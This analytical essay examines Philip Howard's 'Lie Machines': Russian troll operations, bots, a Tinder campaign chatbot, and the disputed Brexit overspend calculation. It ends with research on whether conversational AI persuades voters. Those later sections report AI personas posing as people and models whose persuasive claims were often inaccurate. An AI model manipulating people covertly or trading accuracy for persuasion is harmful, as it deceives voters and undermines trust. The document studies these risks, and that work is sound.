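# Philip N. Howard's "Lie Machines" (2020): its argument, cases, forecasts and remedies

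## What is a lie machine, and how do its three parts work?

*Lie Machines*, published by Yale University Press in May 2020, is Philip N. Howard's book about organised political lying on social media. Howard was then director of the Oxford Internet Institute and led its project on computational propaganda, the use of algorithms, automation and personal data to spread misleading political messages. The book draws on the project's surveys of many countries, interviews with journalists, bot writers and political consultants, and data about Russian accounts. The large platforms gave that data to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which passed it to Howard's team. The six chapters cover the science and technology of lie machines, then production, distribution and marketing in turn, and finally the influence of the whole machine and proposed solutions.

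Howard defines a lie machine as a "system of people and technologies" that spreads "false messages in the service of a political agenda" (p. 13, quoted in Flores-Saviaga's review of *Lie Machines*). The producers are governments, parties and campaigns. They often make the messages through a troll army, an organised and usually paid team that manipulates online discussion under direction. The distributors are social media platforms, whose algorithms choose what each user sees, and bots, which are accounts that software runs wholly or partly. The marketers, mostly consultants, use personal data to decide who should get which message. A single organisation can do all three jobs.

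### Production: the Internet Research Agency

Howard regards Vladimir Putin's government as the first to fund a professional lie machine, according to the book-summary service getAbstract. The main case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose employees posted under false names, at first for Russian readers. In February 2015 a gunman killed the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov near the Kremlin. According to Dwonch's (2020) review of *Lie Machines*, Howard says the IRA then trained its trolls to put out wave after wave of conspiracy theories about the murder. The theories contradicted one another, but this probably didn't make them less effective, because someone who meets several incompatible explanations of a killing has some reason to doubt all of them, including the true one.

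Flores-Saviaga reports that Howard also had a copy of the agency's social media strategy from an anonymous source. Outsiders cannot authenticate such a document. The evidence on the American operation is much better, because the platforms supplied it. In *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues analysed the accounts that Facebook, Twitter and Google had traced to the agency. The agency began tweeting in Russian in 2009. English-language accounts aimed at Americans appeared in 2013 and multiplied at the end of 2014, shortly after the agency's largest sustained Twitter campaign, which supported Russia's actions in Ukraine. Activity on YouTube, Instagram and Facebook followed, in that order.

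The staff posed as many kinds of Americans. Freedland (2020) describes their routine in *Disinformed to Death*, a New York Review of Books essay on Howard's book and two others, drawing on Ben Buchanan's *The Hacker and the State*. Each persona had interests and pet issues, employees worked from a list of US public holidays, and managers scolded them when criticism of Hillary Clinton fell off. The Senate data supports this picture of a managed workforce, as accounts posing as liberals and conservatives operated from the same internet addresses. In Texas in May 2016, two of the agency's Facebook groups, "Heart of Texas" and "United Muslims of America", organised opposing protests on either side of a street.

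The agency urged conservatives to back Donald Trump, while in posts for African Americans it focused on police violence and poverty and recommended boycotting the election. When Facebook closed the agency's Black Matters page in August 2016, the agency opened a replacement within days, named "BM", with gentler themes. It also began buying Google adverts for the associated website and used the Black Matters Twitter account to accuse Facebook of supporting white supremacy.

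Paid advertising was a small part of this. By Howard and colleagues' count, the agency spent about $73,711 on 2,855 Facebook and Instagram adverts, which produced 33.7 million impressions and 3.1 million clicks, at a little over two cents a click. An impression is one showing of an advert, so a single user can account for dozens. Unpaid posts spread much further. Users shared the agency's 67,502 Facebook posts almost 31 million times and gave its Instagram posts nearly 185 million likes. Twenty of the 81 Facebook pages drew 99% of the engagement on that platform, and more than half of the shares came in 2017, after the presidential election.

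The 31 million figure does not show how many people shared the posts. The Oxford study's summary refers to over 30 million users, but its data section counts shares and states that Facebook's figures cannot separate out unique users. The true volume of activity is also unknown, and probably higher, because Facebook handed over only English-language material from a limited set of pages and Google supplied images that computers could not read.

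The study also contains no figure for the agency's staff or total budget. The Washington Post's review of *Lie Machines* (2020) gives 40 to 100 employees and a budget of $10 million. The journalist Adrian Chen wrote of hundreds of employees in a New York Times Magazine investigation that StopFake reposted. The lower number may cover only the people working on the United States, but neither staff figure is reliable enough to support a conclusion.

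Russia is one of 70 countries listed in *The Global Disinformation Order* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2019), an inventory of places where a government agency or political party had used social media to manipulate public opinion. The count was 28 in 2017 and 48 in 2018. Reviewers repeat the 70 more often than any other number, and Freedland describes it as seventy governments with dedicated misinformation teams, which is more than the inventory supports. Bradshaw and Howard found government agencies at work in 44 countries and parties or politicians in 45, with much overlap, and they counted politicians who had merely amassed fake followers, such as Mitt Romney in the United States and Tony Abbott in Australia. They put twelve countries in the top class for capacity, with large permanent staffs and operations both at home and abroad. Another twelve were in the bottom class, where a team might be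 new or dormant, or might be one or two politicians experimenting, and three of those twelve were no longer active.

Bradshaw and Howard systematically reviewed news coverage, then used a search of other literature, country case studies and expert checks. This method misses operations that nobody has exposed. It also makes the growth from 28 to 70 countries hard to interpret. Bradshaw and Howard acknowledge that journalists and researchers had become better at spotting manipulation, that the study's search terms had improved, and that many of the countries had shown signs of manipulation for a decade.

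### Distribution: flooding a hashtag, borrowing a dating profile

The Syrian case dates from 2011, when protesters and reporters used the Twitter hashtag #Syria to follow events on the ground. Towhid (2021), reviewing *Lie Machines* for the Bangladeshi *BIISS Journal*, recounts how bots favourable to the regime filled the hashtag with posts, making it less and less useful for news. Investigators traced the bots to Eghna Development and Support, a company in Bahrain. A large volume of posts can make a channel useless without persuading anybody, and an outside contractor can supply it.

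It is less clear how much bots matter in ordinary political argument. Gorwa (2017), in *Computational Propaganda in Poland*, a study for the Oxford project, found that a tiny number of very active right-wing accounts, which he suspected were automated, produced more than 20% of the political tweets collected over three weeks. But the number of tweets an account posts is a poor measure of the attention it gets. Panoptykon Foundation's *Digital Propaganda or 'Normal' Political Polarization?*, also about Polish Twitter, concluded that politicians, journalists and established media shaped the debate, and that bots could boost a trend but could not create one alone. Bradshaw and Howard's inventory points the same way, since it lists human-run fake accounts in more countries than bots.

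Howard's oddest example of distribution comes from the 2017 British general election. Two young campaigners, Yara Rodrigues Fowler and Charlotte Goodman, worked with two software engineers on a chatbot for the dating app Tinder. About 150 volunteers lent their own profiles for two hours each, according to Global Dating Insights' *Campaigners Built a Tinder Chatbot to Persuade Young People in Swing Seats*, and the bot made those profiles appear to be in closely fought constituencies. It then asked matches whether they were going to vote, and for whom. *Tinder nightmares*, a Wired article by Robert Gorwa and Doug Guilbeault, quotes the makers' explanation that users who were undecided or leaned right received a list of Labour policies or a criticism of Conservative ones. The Labour material covered topics such as tuition fees and the minimum wage.

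The bot's makers counted over 30,000 messages in the two days before the vote, according to a New York Times article that Democracy Chronicles excerpted. A crowdfunding appeal for £500 paid for the bot. Activists used it again in the 2019 election, and Sifted reported that its tone was then brasher and openly hostile to Boris Johnson.

### Marketing: two firms without names

In Howard's scheme, marketing directs a message to the people most likely to accept it. It relies on data that most citizens do not know anyone holds. In Towhid's summary, a campaign can combine a person's political affiliation with credit card records to infer what that person is likely to believe, then choose what message to send, when, and to which device. This practice, called microtargeting, is also used in door-to-door canvassing. Howard describes canvassers' apps, used in the Trump and Brexit campaigns, that marked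 which households were receptive, supplied a script to suit the resident's personality, and sent the resident's reaction back to headquarters. Towhid cites a 2017 Vice article for the apps, so this part of the account is second-hand.

In the last step of distribution, ordinary users pass junk news (sensational, conspiratorial or severely biased material presented as news) to their friends. *A Modern Cautionary Tale* (2020), Claire Wyszynski's review in Diplomatic Courier, explains that organised campaigns encourage this because people trust what they receive from someone they know.

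To show the trade from inside, Howard interviewed and observed two companies, which he calls Imitacja Consulting in Poland and Imitação Services in Brazil, invented names that both mean "imitation". The firms created false political identities and used them to seed misinformation across several platforms for paying clients.

Howard presumably needed the pseudonyms to get access, but they prevent anyone else from looking up the firms' clients or accounts, asking a former employee, or finding out whether the work had any effect. A consultant describing the business to a researcher also has a salesman's incentive to make it sound formidable.

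A case in Gorwa's study shows the difficulty. Gorwa describes an unnamed Polish communications firm on the word of one anonymous consultant there. It is plausibly the company Howard calls Imitacja, though this is a guess. The consultant said that over ten years the firm had created more than 40,000 identities, each with accounts on several sites, for commercial clients and political campaigns, and that each employee ran up to fifteen at a time. Running all 40,000 at once would therefore take about 2,700 employees. Either the firm had discarded or left idle nearly all of them, or the figure is inflated, and the reader cannot tell which.

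The consultant's remarks about method are more believable, partly because they are modest. The firm targeted journalists, bloggers and activists rather than trying to change public opinion directly, and gave them the impression that their own followers held a certain view. It thought bots were too crude for persuasion and kept them for spam, or for making a rival candidate appear to be using bots. Gorwa notes that a 2017 report by Facebook's security team describes a similar pattern of manually run accounts infiltrating influential groups.

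Reporters have since documented firms of this kind by name. The journalist Katarzyna Pruszkiewicz spent six months undercover at Cat@Net, a company in Wrocław. VSquare's *I Went Undercover at a Polish Troll Farm* quotes a source who said that the firm's employees used hundreds of fictitious accounts and worked for Polish public television, and that the company received a state subsidy for employing disabled people. Sophos, a security company, notes that the accounts trolled on both sides of politics and that Cat@Net calls itself an "ePR firm". *#ElectionWatch* (2018), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, identified a network of young Brazilians who sold likes and followers for cash and had already boosted partisan content in Mexico.

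This kind of operation still exists. DFRLab's *Polskanews.org* (2026) describes a foreign operation posing as a Polish news site, with an apparently fictitious commentator named "Marek Kołodziejczyk". Much of the site's opinion and military coverage was original writing, so someone was putting effort into it.

These cases don't support Howard's claim, quoted by Towhid, that it is "safe to say" every country has a homegrown consultancy specialising in political misinformation. His own inventory with Bradshaw found state actors working with private firms in 25 of 70 countries. The real number is surely higher, given how the inventory was compiled, but Howard is guessing when he says every country has such a consultancy.

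### Where the concept strains

The weakest word in the definition is "false". Freedland reviews Howard's book alongside *Active Measures*, a history of disinformation by Thomas Rid, who warns against assuming that disinformation consists of untrue statements. Russian hackers stole the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, and WikiLeaks published them in 2016. The emails were genuine, but the hint that a Democratic insider had leaked them was false.

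Much of the IRA's output was similar. Howard and colleagues found that in 2015 most posts on the conservative pages were patriotic slogans and positive stories about the armed services. The main page for Muslim Americans praised Islam and condemned terrorist attacks. A good deal of this was opinion or true, but paid employees in St Petersburg wrote it under false identities, such as that of a worried Texan.

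The Tinder bot raises the same problem on a small scale. Read strictly, Howard's definition does not cover it, because a list of Labour policies is not a false message. Towhid quotes a slightly broader wording from the book, about putting "an untrue claim into service of political ideology", which might cover the bot because it falsely implied that a real person nearby was typing. On balance, the bot counts as computational propaganda but not as a lie machine proper, because its distribution was automated and its sender deceptive, but its content was ordinary campaigning.

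One could repair the definition by letting "false" cover the speaker's identity as well as the statement. It would then include the Podesta leak and all of the IRA's work, as any useful definition must. But it would also include the Tinder bot and probably a lot of routine public relations, where one person writes and another signs, so Howard's label would cover conduct that few people would call lying.

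Towhid makes a similar point when he criticises the title. He argues that political claims have grey areas that even professional fact-checkers can't resolve, and the book mostly uses milder names for Howard's cases, such as propaganda, misinformation and junk news. This is a fair objection to the title, but it matters less for the three-part scheme, which describes how an organisation makes and delivers a message and would work equally well for half-truths.

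His other complaint is that the book is thin on countries beyond the United States, Britain and Russia, with one hasty paragraph on Myanmar and passing mentions of India, Pakistan, Thailand and Vietnam. This gap looks worse beside the inventory, in which Bradshaw and Howard placed twelve countries in the top class for capacity. Three of those are in East and Southeast Asia (China, Myanmar and Vietnam) and six are in the Middle East, while Britain is a class lower. Language may explain part of the gap, as the inventory relied only on English-language reporting for those three Asian countries.

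Dwonch wonders whether Howard meant the book as a critique of the right only, given its conclusions about Trump's election and the Vote Leave campaign. The examples do lean toward the right, but the scheme fits Venezuela's government as readily as Russia's, and the Tinder activists worked for Labour. Wyszynski reads Howard as saying that lie machines follow no single ideology, though the far right has been especially susceptible to junk news.

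Dwonch also asks a harder question, whether lie machines create distrust or merely reproduce distrust that has other causes, including economic inequality and gaps in education. Howard's definition covers producers, distributors and marketers, but not the audience or why it responds. Yet the IRA's appeals to African Americans drew on real grievances about policing and prisons. Howard and Bradshaw acknowledged such causes in their 2019 inventory, where they called computational propaganda a symptom of long-standing challenges to democracy and wrote that polarisation and distrust existed before social media and the internet.

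## Can a lie machine change the result of a vote?

In his fifth chapter, "Tracing impact and influence", Howard argues that a lie machine can decide a close vote without moving most of the public, because swaying a small group of people in the right places is enough. He is right that small shifts can change a result. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump won Michigan by 0.23% of the vote, Pennsylvania by 0.72% and Wisconsin by 0.77%, and shifts too small for a poll to detect would have made Hillary Clinton president. But almost anything could have decided a contest that close, including a candidate's travel schedule. Howard therefore has to show that a lie machine moved roughly the required number of people, which is much harder than showing that the number was small.

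His main American evidence is a count of links shared on Twitter during the 2016 campaign. His Oxford team found that users shared about one link to junk news for every link to professional news, with the junk concentrated in swing states. The count doesn't show how many people opened the links, and people who share a partisan story mostly agree with it already. Twitter users in Michigan are also a poor sample of Michigan's undecided voters. The concentration in swing states is suggestive, but everyone campaigns harder there, so one would expect more political material of every kind.

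In an extract on the Oxford Internet Institute site, the Washington Post's reviewer credited Howard's team with showing that the IRA flooded swing districts with misleading or inflammatory adverts. The reviewer also wrote that the best analysis suggests Russian trolls did not change the 2016 result, but did not name the analysis.

### The Brexit calculation

Howard estimated the size of the effect only for Britain's referendum of 23 June 2016 on leaving the European Union. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, is best remembered for claiming that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, a gross figure that ignored the country's rebate. The campaign tested many versions of its Facebook adverts, kept those that drew the best response, and aimed them at people whose Facebook activity suggested they were persuadable. A campaign can learn from such tests which adverts people click on, but not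 how they then vote.

The law limited Vote Leave's spending to £7 million. Late in the campaign, Vote Leave gave more than £600,000 to a smaller group called BeLeave, and the money went to Aggregate IQ, the Canadian data company that Vote Leave was already using. In July 2018 the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign finance, concluded that the two groups had worked to a common plan, so BeLeave's spending of £676,015 should have counted as Vote Leave's. That brought Vote Leave's total to £7,449,079, according to the Commission's findings as quoted in The Conversation's *Brexit campaigners fined*. The evidence included Aggregate IQ's use of identical target lists for the two groups' adverts. The Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000.

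Four British citizens who had lived abroad too long to vote in the referendum asked the High Court to declare the result unlawful because of this and other breaches. Howard wrote an expert report for them, dated 30 November 2018. In the claimants' press release on ResponseSource, *Illegal Vote Leave advertising overspend on Facebook altered EU referendum result*, he called it "very likely" that the excess spending had altered the result and described his estimates of voter behaviour as conservative.

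The calculation has three steps. Vote Leave's adverts reached 80 million Facebook users. Ten per cent of them, or 8 million, clicked. Ten per cent of those, or 800,000, switched from Remain to Leave. Leave had won by 1,269,501 votes, and because each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, 634,751 switches would have reversed the result. The Independent reported the conclusion prominently, and two critics soon criticised the calculation in detail in The Spectator.

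The first figure is the easiest to reject, since the United Kingdom had fewer than 80 million inhabitants. Masters, a volunteer "statistical ambassador" for the Royal Statistical Society, explains in *Did Vote Leave's overspending win the referendum for Brexit?* that Howard appears to have added up the number of people reached each day, so someone who saw adverts on five days counts as five people. The total also seems to include posts that users shared for free, which cannot have been part of any overspending. Masters estimates that 55% of Britain's roughly 46 million registered voters were on Facebook, which gives an upper limit of 25.6 million electors.

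Masters also objects to Howard's 10% click rate, because the average for British digital adverts in 2016 was about 0.5%. As Masters acknowledges, however, the 0.5% is per impression, and a person who sees many adverts has many chances to click, which weakens the objection. According to the Diplomatic Courier review, the book puts Vote Leave's Facebook impressions at over 891 million, or about 35 for each of the 25.6 million electors. If each impression had an independent 0.5% chance of a click, about 16% of people would click at least once. The true share would be lower because keen supporters click repeatedly, but 10% is not absurd over a whole campaign, though it is much less plausible for the last few days alone.

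The weakness in Howard's estimate is the rate of switching. It assumes that one in ten people who clicked on a Leave advert were Remain voters who then changed sides, but someone who clicks on such an advert is quite likely to be a Leave voter already. As Masters points out, 800,000 switches would be 3.1% of all the electors on Facebook. A prominent social media banner that urged Americans to vote in 2012 raised turnout by an estimated 0.24 percentage points, and getting a person to vote is presumably easier than getting one to change sides. Ball's *We Remainers need to stop trying to convince ourselves the referendum was stolen* cites an academic review of 49 studies, which found that political advertising had no effect. Howard's own 2005 book, *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen*, also gives a lower rate, with 1% of people clicking, 10% of those believing what they read, and 10%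 of the believers acting on it.

| Audience | Clicking | Switching, of those who click | Votes switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million (Howard's report) | 10% | 10% | 800,000 |
| 25.6 million (Masters's upper limit) | 10% | 10% | 256,000 |
| 25.6 million, with the rates in Howard's 2005 book | 1% | 1% | 2,560 |

Correcting the audience figure is enough to overturn Howard's conclusion, even at his own rates. For 634,751 people to change sides, the extra adverts would have had to sway about one in forty of all the electors on Facebook.

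Ball, a Remain supporter himself, adds that Howard did little to separate the adverts that the overspending bought from the rest of Vote Leave's advertising. He also thinks adverts more often win over undecided voters or get lukewarm supporters to the polls. Each new Leave voter adds only one vote to the margin, so if the adverts worked by raising turnout, they would have needed to bring out about 1.27 million people to change the result.

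Howard's report also left out Remain's adverts, and registered Remain campaigners reported spending £19.3 million, against £13.3 million for Leave. In Howard's favour, the press release says the official Remain campaign reached its own limit and stopped its digital advertising on the last day, when Vote Leave should already have stopped. The release also cites research in which 20% to 30% of voters made up or changed their minds in the final week. That would be between 6.7 and 10 million people, and the result would have changed if between one in eleven and one in sixteen of them had switched from Leave to Remain. An argument based on late deciders would have been better than Howard's, but it would still have lacked any measurement of how the adverts affected them.

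### Two days or ten?

The press release and Masters describe different periods of overspending. According to the release, Vote Leave passed its limit on the afternoon of Tuesday 21 June, which gave it "two extra days" of advertising before the vote on Thursday. Masters puts the period at ten days. That may be when Aggregate IQ was spending BeLeave's money, since the payments date from June.

Howard's figure of two days matches his own side's description of the advertising that the limit should have prevented, but the audience of 80 million almost certainly comes from a longer period. Even if all of Masters's 25.6 million electors had seen a Vote Leave advert every day, the daily audiences would not have added up to 80 million until the fourth day. Howard therefore seems to have attributed to two days of illegal advertising an audience that took much longer to reach, and much of the advertising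 over that longer period would have been within the limit.

It is less certain how much of the 2018 calculation *Lie Machines* repeats. According to the Diplomatic Courier reviewer, the book gives a 10% conversion rate and says that at least eight million users were exposed to the messages during the overspending. In the 2018 calculation, eight million was the number who clicked, so either Howard or the reviewer has presented the number who clicked as the number who saw the messages. The reviewer mentions no second 10% rate and no 800,000 converts. Howard may have dropped that step, or the reviewer may have left it out. If the audience was eight million, the 2018 rates would give only 80,000 switched votes.

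According to the review, Howard also says that 600,000 more votes for Remain would have kept Britain in the EU. That figure is roughly right if it means Leave voters switching to Remain, but wrong if it means additional votes, because Remain needed more than twice as many.

### The courts

The claimants applied to use Howard's report on 3 December 2018, four days before the hearing. Ouseley (2018), the High Court judge, refused to admit it because the government had no fair chance to answer it, and said it would have carried no weight anyway. He called it "palpable nonsense" to treat 80 million Facebook users as individual voters. He also said that Howard had not shown how his data justified the conversion rates, had written as if nobody could abstain, and had ignored everything else that goes into a person's decision.

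Ouseley dismissed the case mainly because the claimants had waited too long. He also thought that, if a court could set aside a referendum at all, it would need sound evidence that the result would have been different without the illegal acts, and he found none. But he did not find that the overspending had no effect. The hearing was about whether the case could proceed, and nobody cross-examined Howard.

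When the claimants' barrister sought permission to appeal, she relied on the size of the overspending and the roughly 600,000 votes needed to reverse the result, not on Howard's report. Hickinbottom (2019), in *Wilson & Ors, R (On the Application Of) v The Prime Minister*, held that these were no evidence of an effect, and agreed with the government's barrister that the report was "clearly highly problematic". He also misstated the report's overall conversion rate as 0.1%. Howard's two steps of 10% multiply to 1%, and 0.1% of 80 million would have been only 80,000.

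Howard does not appear to have published a reply to Masters, Ball or the judges, but he wrote an addendum to his report that may have dealt with some of the criticism. The addendum is dated 6 December, the day before the hearing.

### Testing for changed votes

The Brexit calculation fails, but some other lie machine may still have changed votes. In the best-known test, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. Most exposure to the agency's tweets came through retweets by ordinary accounts. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as much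 exposure as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is good evidence against the idea that the IRA's tweets persuaded large numbers of Americans, and the people who saw most of them needed the least persuading to vote for Trump. It is weaker evidence against the small-margins argument. One per cent of the sample is fifteen people, and a survey of this size could not detect a quarter-point shift in Michigan. The survey also leaves out Facebook and Instagram, where the IRA urged African Americans to boycott the election.

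Experiments on Facebook have been much larger. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that, before the 2020 presidential election, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Those users saw less uncivil language, but none of the eight attitudes tested changed measurably, including their evaluations of the candidates and belief in false claims. This result bears on Howard's account of distribution, in which algorithms show people what they already agree with. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues tested political advertising by removing it from the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the same election. They detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

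The advertising experiment is strong evidence against the persuasion rate in Howard's Brexit calculation. But it removed both sides' adverts at once, so it cannot show what happens when one side advertises and the other has stopped. Most of those adverts also came from ordinary campaigns, which had no interest in hiding who they were.

The strongest support for Howard comes from a study of disguised adverts, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026). About 13,500 Americans installed software that recorded the adverts they saw on Facebook in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues then matched these participants to official turnout records. They used a list of typical phrases to identify 59,771 voter suppression adverts, all from groups that had not reported their campaigning to the authorities.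 This broad category includes calls for a boycott and false information about voting, but also promotion of third-party candidates and attacks on a candidate from the voter's own side.

Non-white residents of mostly non-white counties in battleground states received the most of these adverts. Kim and colleagues weighted the participants so that people who had seen at least one such advert matched those who had seen none on 35 characteristics. They estimated turnout of 65.89% in the first group and 67.75% in the second. This average gap of 1.86 points is small, but the gap was 17.3 points among non-white voters in the most heavily targeted places.

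If these numbers are right, Howard's small-margins argument is right too, at least for turnout. Nobody assigned the adverts at random, though, and an advertiser who targets people already unlikely to vote would produce the same pattern without affecting anybody. The weighting is meant to correct for this, and a check against 2012 turnout supports it. But the gap was not statistically significant when Kim and colleagues compared people who saw suppression adverts with just those who saw other political adverts, or with just those who saw no political adverts. The estimates for some of the targeted groups are also imprecise.

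Kim and colleagues translate the average gap into about 4.7 million lost votes nationally. That is 1.86% of the entire voting-age population of about 250 million, so it would be correct only if every American adult had seen one of the adverts. Howard's figure of 80 million involves a similar mistake. The study makes it plausible that targeted adverts kept some people at home in close states, but it does not establish that the adverts elected Trump.

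### Changing the subject

Votes may be the wrong thing to measure. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, studied Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that invents stories, plants them somewhere obscure and pays social media influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeat them. Between July 2023 and December 2024, it released eleven false stories claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, for example, so the researchers could track each story by its keywords and compare the four weeks before its release with the weeks after it.

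In the first week, posts with the keywords rose from almost nothing to about 7.6% of all posts on X that mentioned the couple, then fell to about 1% a week later. The stories' share of Google searches was also up, by 5.3 percentage points in the first week and 2.5 in the second. Posts implying that Zelenskyy was corrupt, on any grounds, rose from about 10% to 17% and then immediately fell back. Warren and colleagues calculate that, because the campaign kept releasing new stories, such accusations took up about 10% more of the conversation over the whole period than they otherwise would have.

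Eleven stories is a small sample, and other news about corruption could have coincided with some of them. But the timing is so consistent that other news is unlikely to explain the first-week jump. Some posts may have come from fake accounts, but dropping accounts with few followers did not weaken the results, and the rise in searches suggests that real people were curious. Some of those people were probably checking whether the story was true, so a search doesn't show that someone believed it.

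Warren and colleagues think earlier studies may have understated the effect of propaganda by comparing people who received a message with people who did not. Someone who never saw the message may still hear the story from a friend in the friend's own words, which shrinks the measured difference between the two groups. This is a reasonable criticism of Eady and colleagues' design, although their count of retweets captures some of this indirect exposure.

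Linvill argues in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, a Tech Policy Press interview (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion. In one suggestive case, the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared, while arguing against funding Ukraine. But she may well have opposed the funding anyway, and Warren and colleagues did not measure whether any politician changed position. Their results support the claim that a lie machine can capture public attention for a week at a time, which is much less than Howard claimed for Brexit.

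## What did Howard forecast about artificial intelligence, and has it happened?

*Lie Machines* came out in May 2020, two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The political bots that Howard had studied mostly repeated prepared messages, and he expected artificial intelligence (AI) to replace them with something much more convincing. His reviewers report five forecasts that are definite enough to check:

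- AI-driven fake users will hold conversations. Towhid's review of *Lie Machines* describes them as dynamic and interactive, and Flores-Saviaga's review of *Lie Machines* compares them to human friends and family.
- Such personas will turn up in private messages. Freedland mentions WhatsApp and "digital personalities" that look and sound like people the user knows.
- Political parties in democracies will use AI on one another and on voters.
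- Foreign governments will use the same techniques in influence operations.
- Campaigns will build personalised propaganda from data that sensors in consumer products record.

None of these forecasts has a date, so none can be proved wrong by a missed deadline. Howard wrote that the only question about the parties was when they would start. Towhid's footnote for that remark cites Howard's 2015 book *Pax Technica*, so the forecast may be five years older than *Lie Machines*.

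The reviewers describe Howard's forecasts separately, but they fit together as one mechanism. Internet-connected products record when a person sleeps, eats and goes out. A model uses this behaviour to infer what the person is like and which argument might appeal to them. A fake user then makes that argument in conversation, and the person's replies help the model choose what to try next. Freedland quotes Howard as saying that we have been "focusing on the wrong internet", because household objects reveal more about people than their browsers do. The mechanism assumes that conversation with software persuades people, and that detailed personal information makes it more persuasive. Recent experiments support the first assumption much more strongly than the second.

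### Can a model talk people round?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points relative to a control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

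Persuasion did not require an expensive model. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of one small open model from about six points to nine, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop.

Voters are harder to persuade about presidential candidates than about policies. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the gain lasted a month. According to a summary of Lin and colleagues' article, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the effect was about ten points in similar experiments around the 2025 elections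 in Canada and Poland. The American effect was presumably smaller because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. The summary lists GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 among the models used.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, and more persuasive than 19 professional canvassers by 5.9. It also changed what people did, at least with small sums. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by about 7 pence.

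The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Once the researchers held the model to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and participants rated it as more human. A model posing as a friend, as in Howard's forecast, would need the same limits, because anyone would notice a friend who answered a casual text instantly with 300 words. It would lose its advantage over skilled humans, but it would still argue about as well as a coached debating champion, and an operator could run thousands of copies.

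Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such dialogues worked even when people took the AI for a human. But in these experiments people talked to a stranger, not to a model posing as someone they knew, which is the case Howard's comparison with friends and family suggests.

Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting changes in belief, but it offers very little reassurance about elections, because a campaign that talks to people in the final week needs the effect to last only a few days.

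### How much does personal data add?

Tailoring AI messages to the individual has made them only slightly more persuasive so far. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions trained them on nine further facts such as age, gender and party. This tailoring added 0.43 points on average and always less than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. According to the summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, removing the tailoring made no significant difference in Canada or Poland, while removing facts and evidence cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

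Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But they found no clear benefit from interaction, while the much larger British experiments found a big benefit, so their study may have been unable to detect modest gains from tailoring.

These results may arise because tailoring helps only if different groups respond differently to the same message. Researchers dispute how much responses differ, according to the introduction to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. If good evidence moves most people in the same direction, data on their recent purchases does little to make a model more persuasive.

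These experiments don't refute Howard's emphasis on personal data. The models worked from survey answers, not from shopping records or sleep patterns, which might reveal things that people leave out of a survey. In Howard's account, marketers also use data to choose whom to contact. The researchers recruited participants from survey panels and assigned them to models at random, so they couldn't measure how much it helps to find the undecided voters in a close district. Howard's argument may well hold for targeting, but it looks weak as an account of how AI would make each message more persuasive.

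### Falsehood as a by-product

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In the 2025 British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate when fact-checked. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by about 16 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

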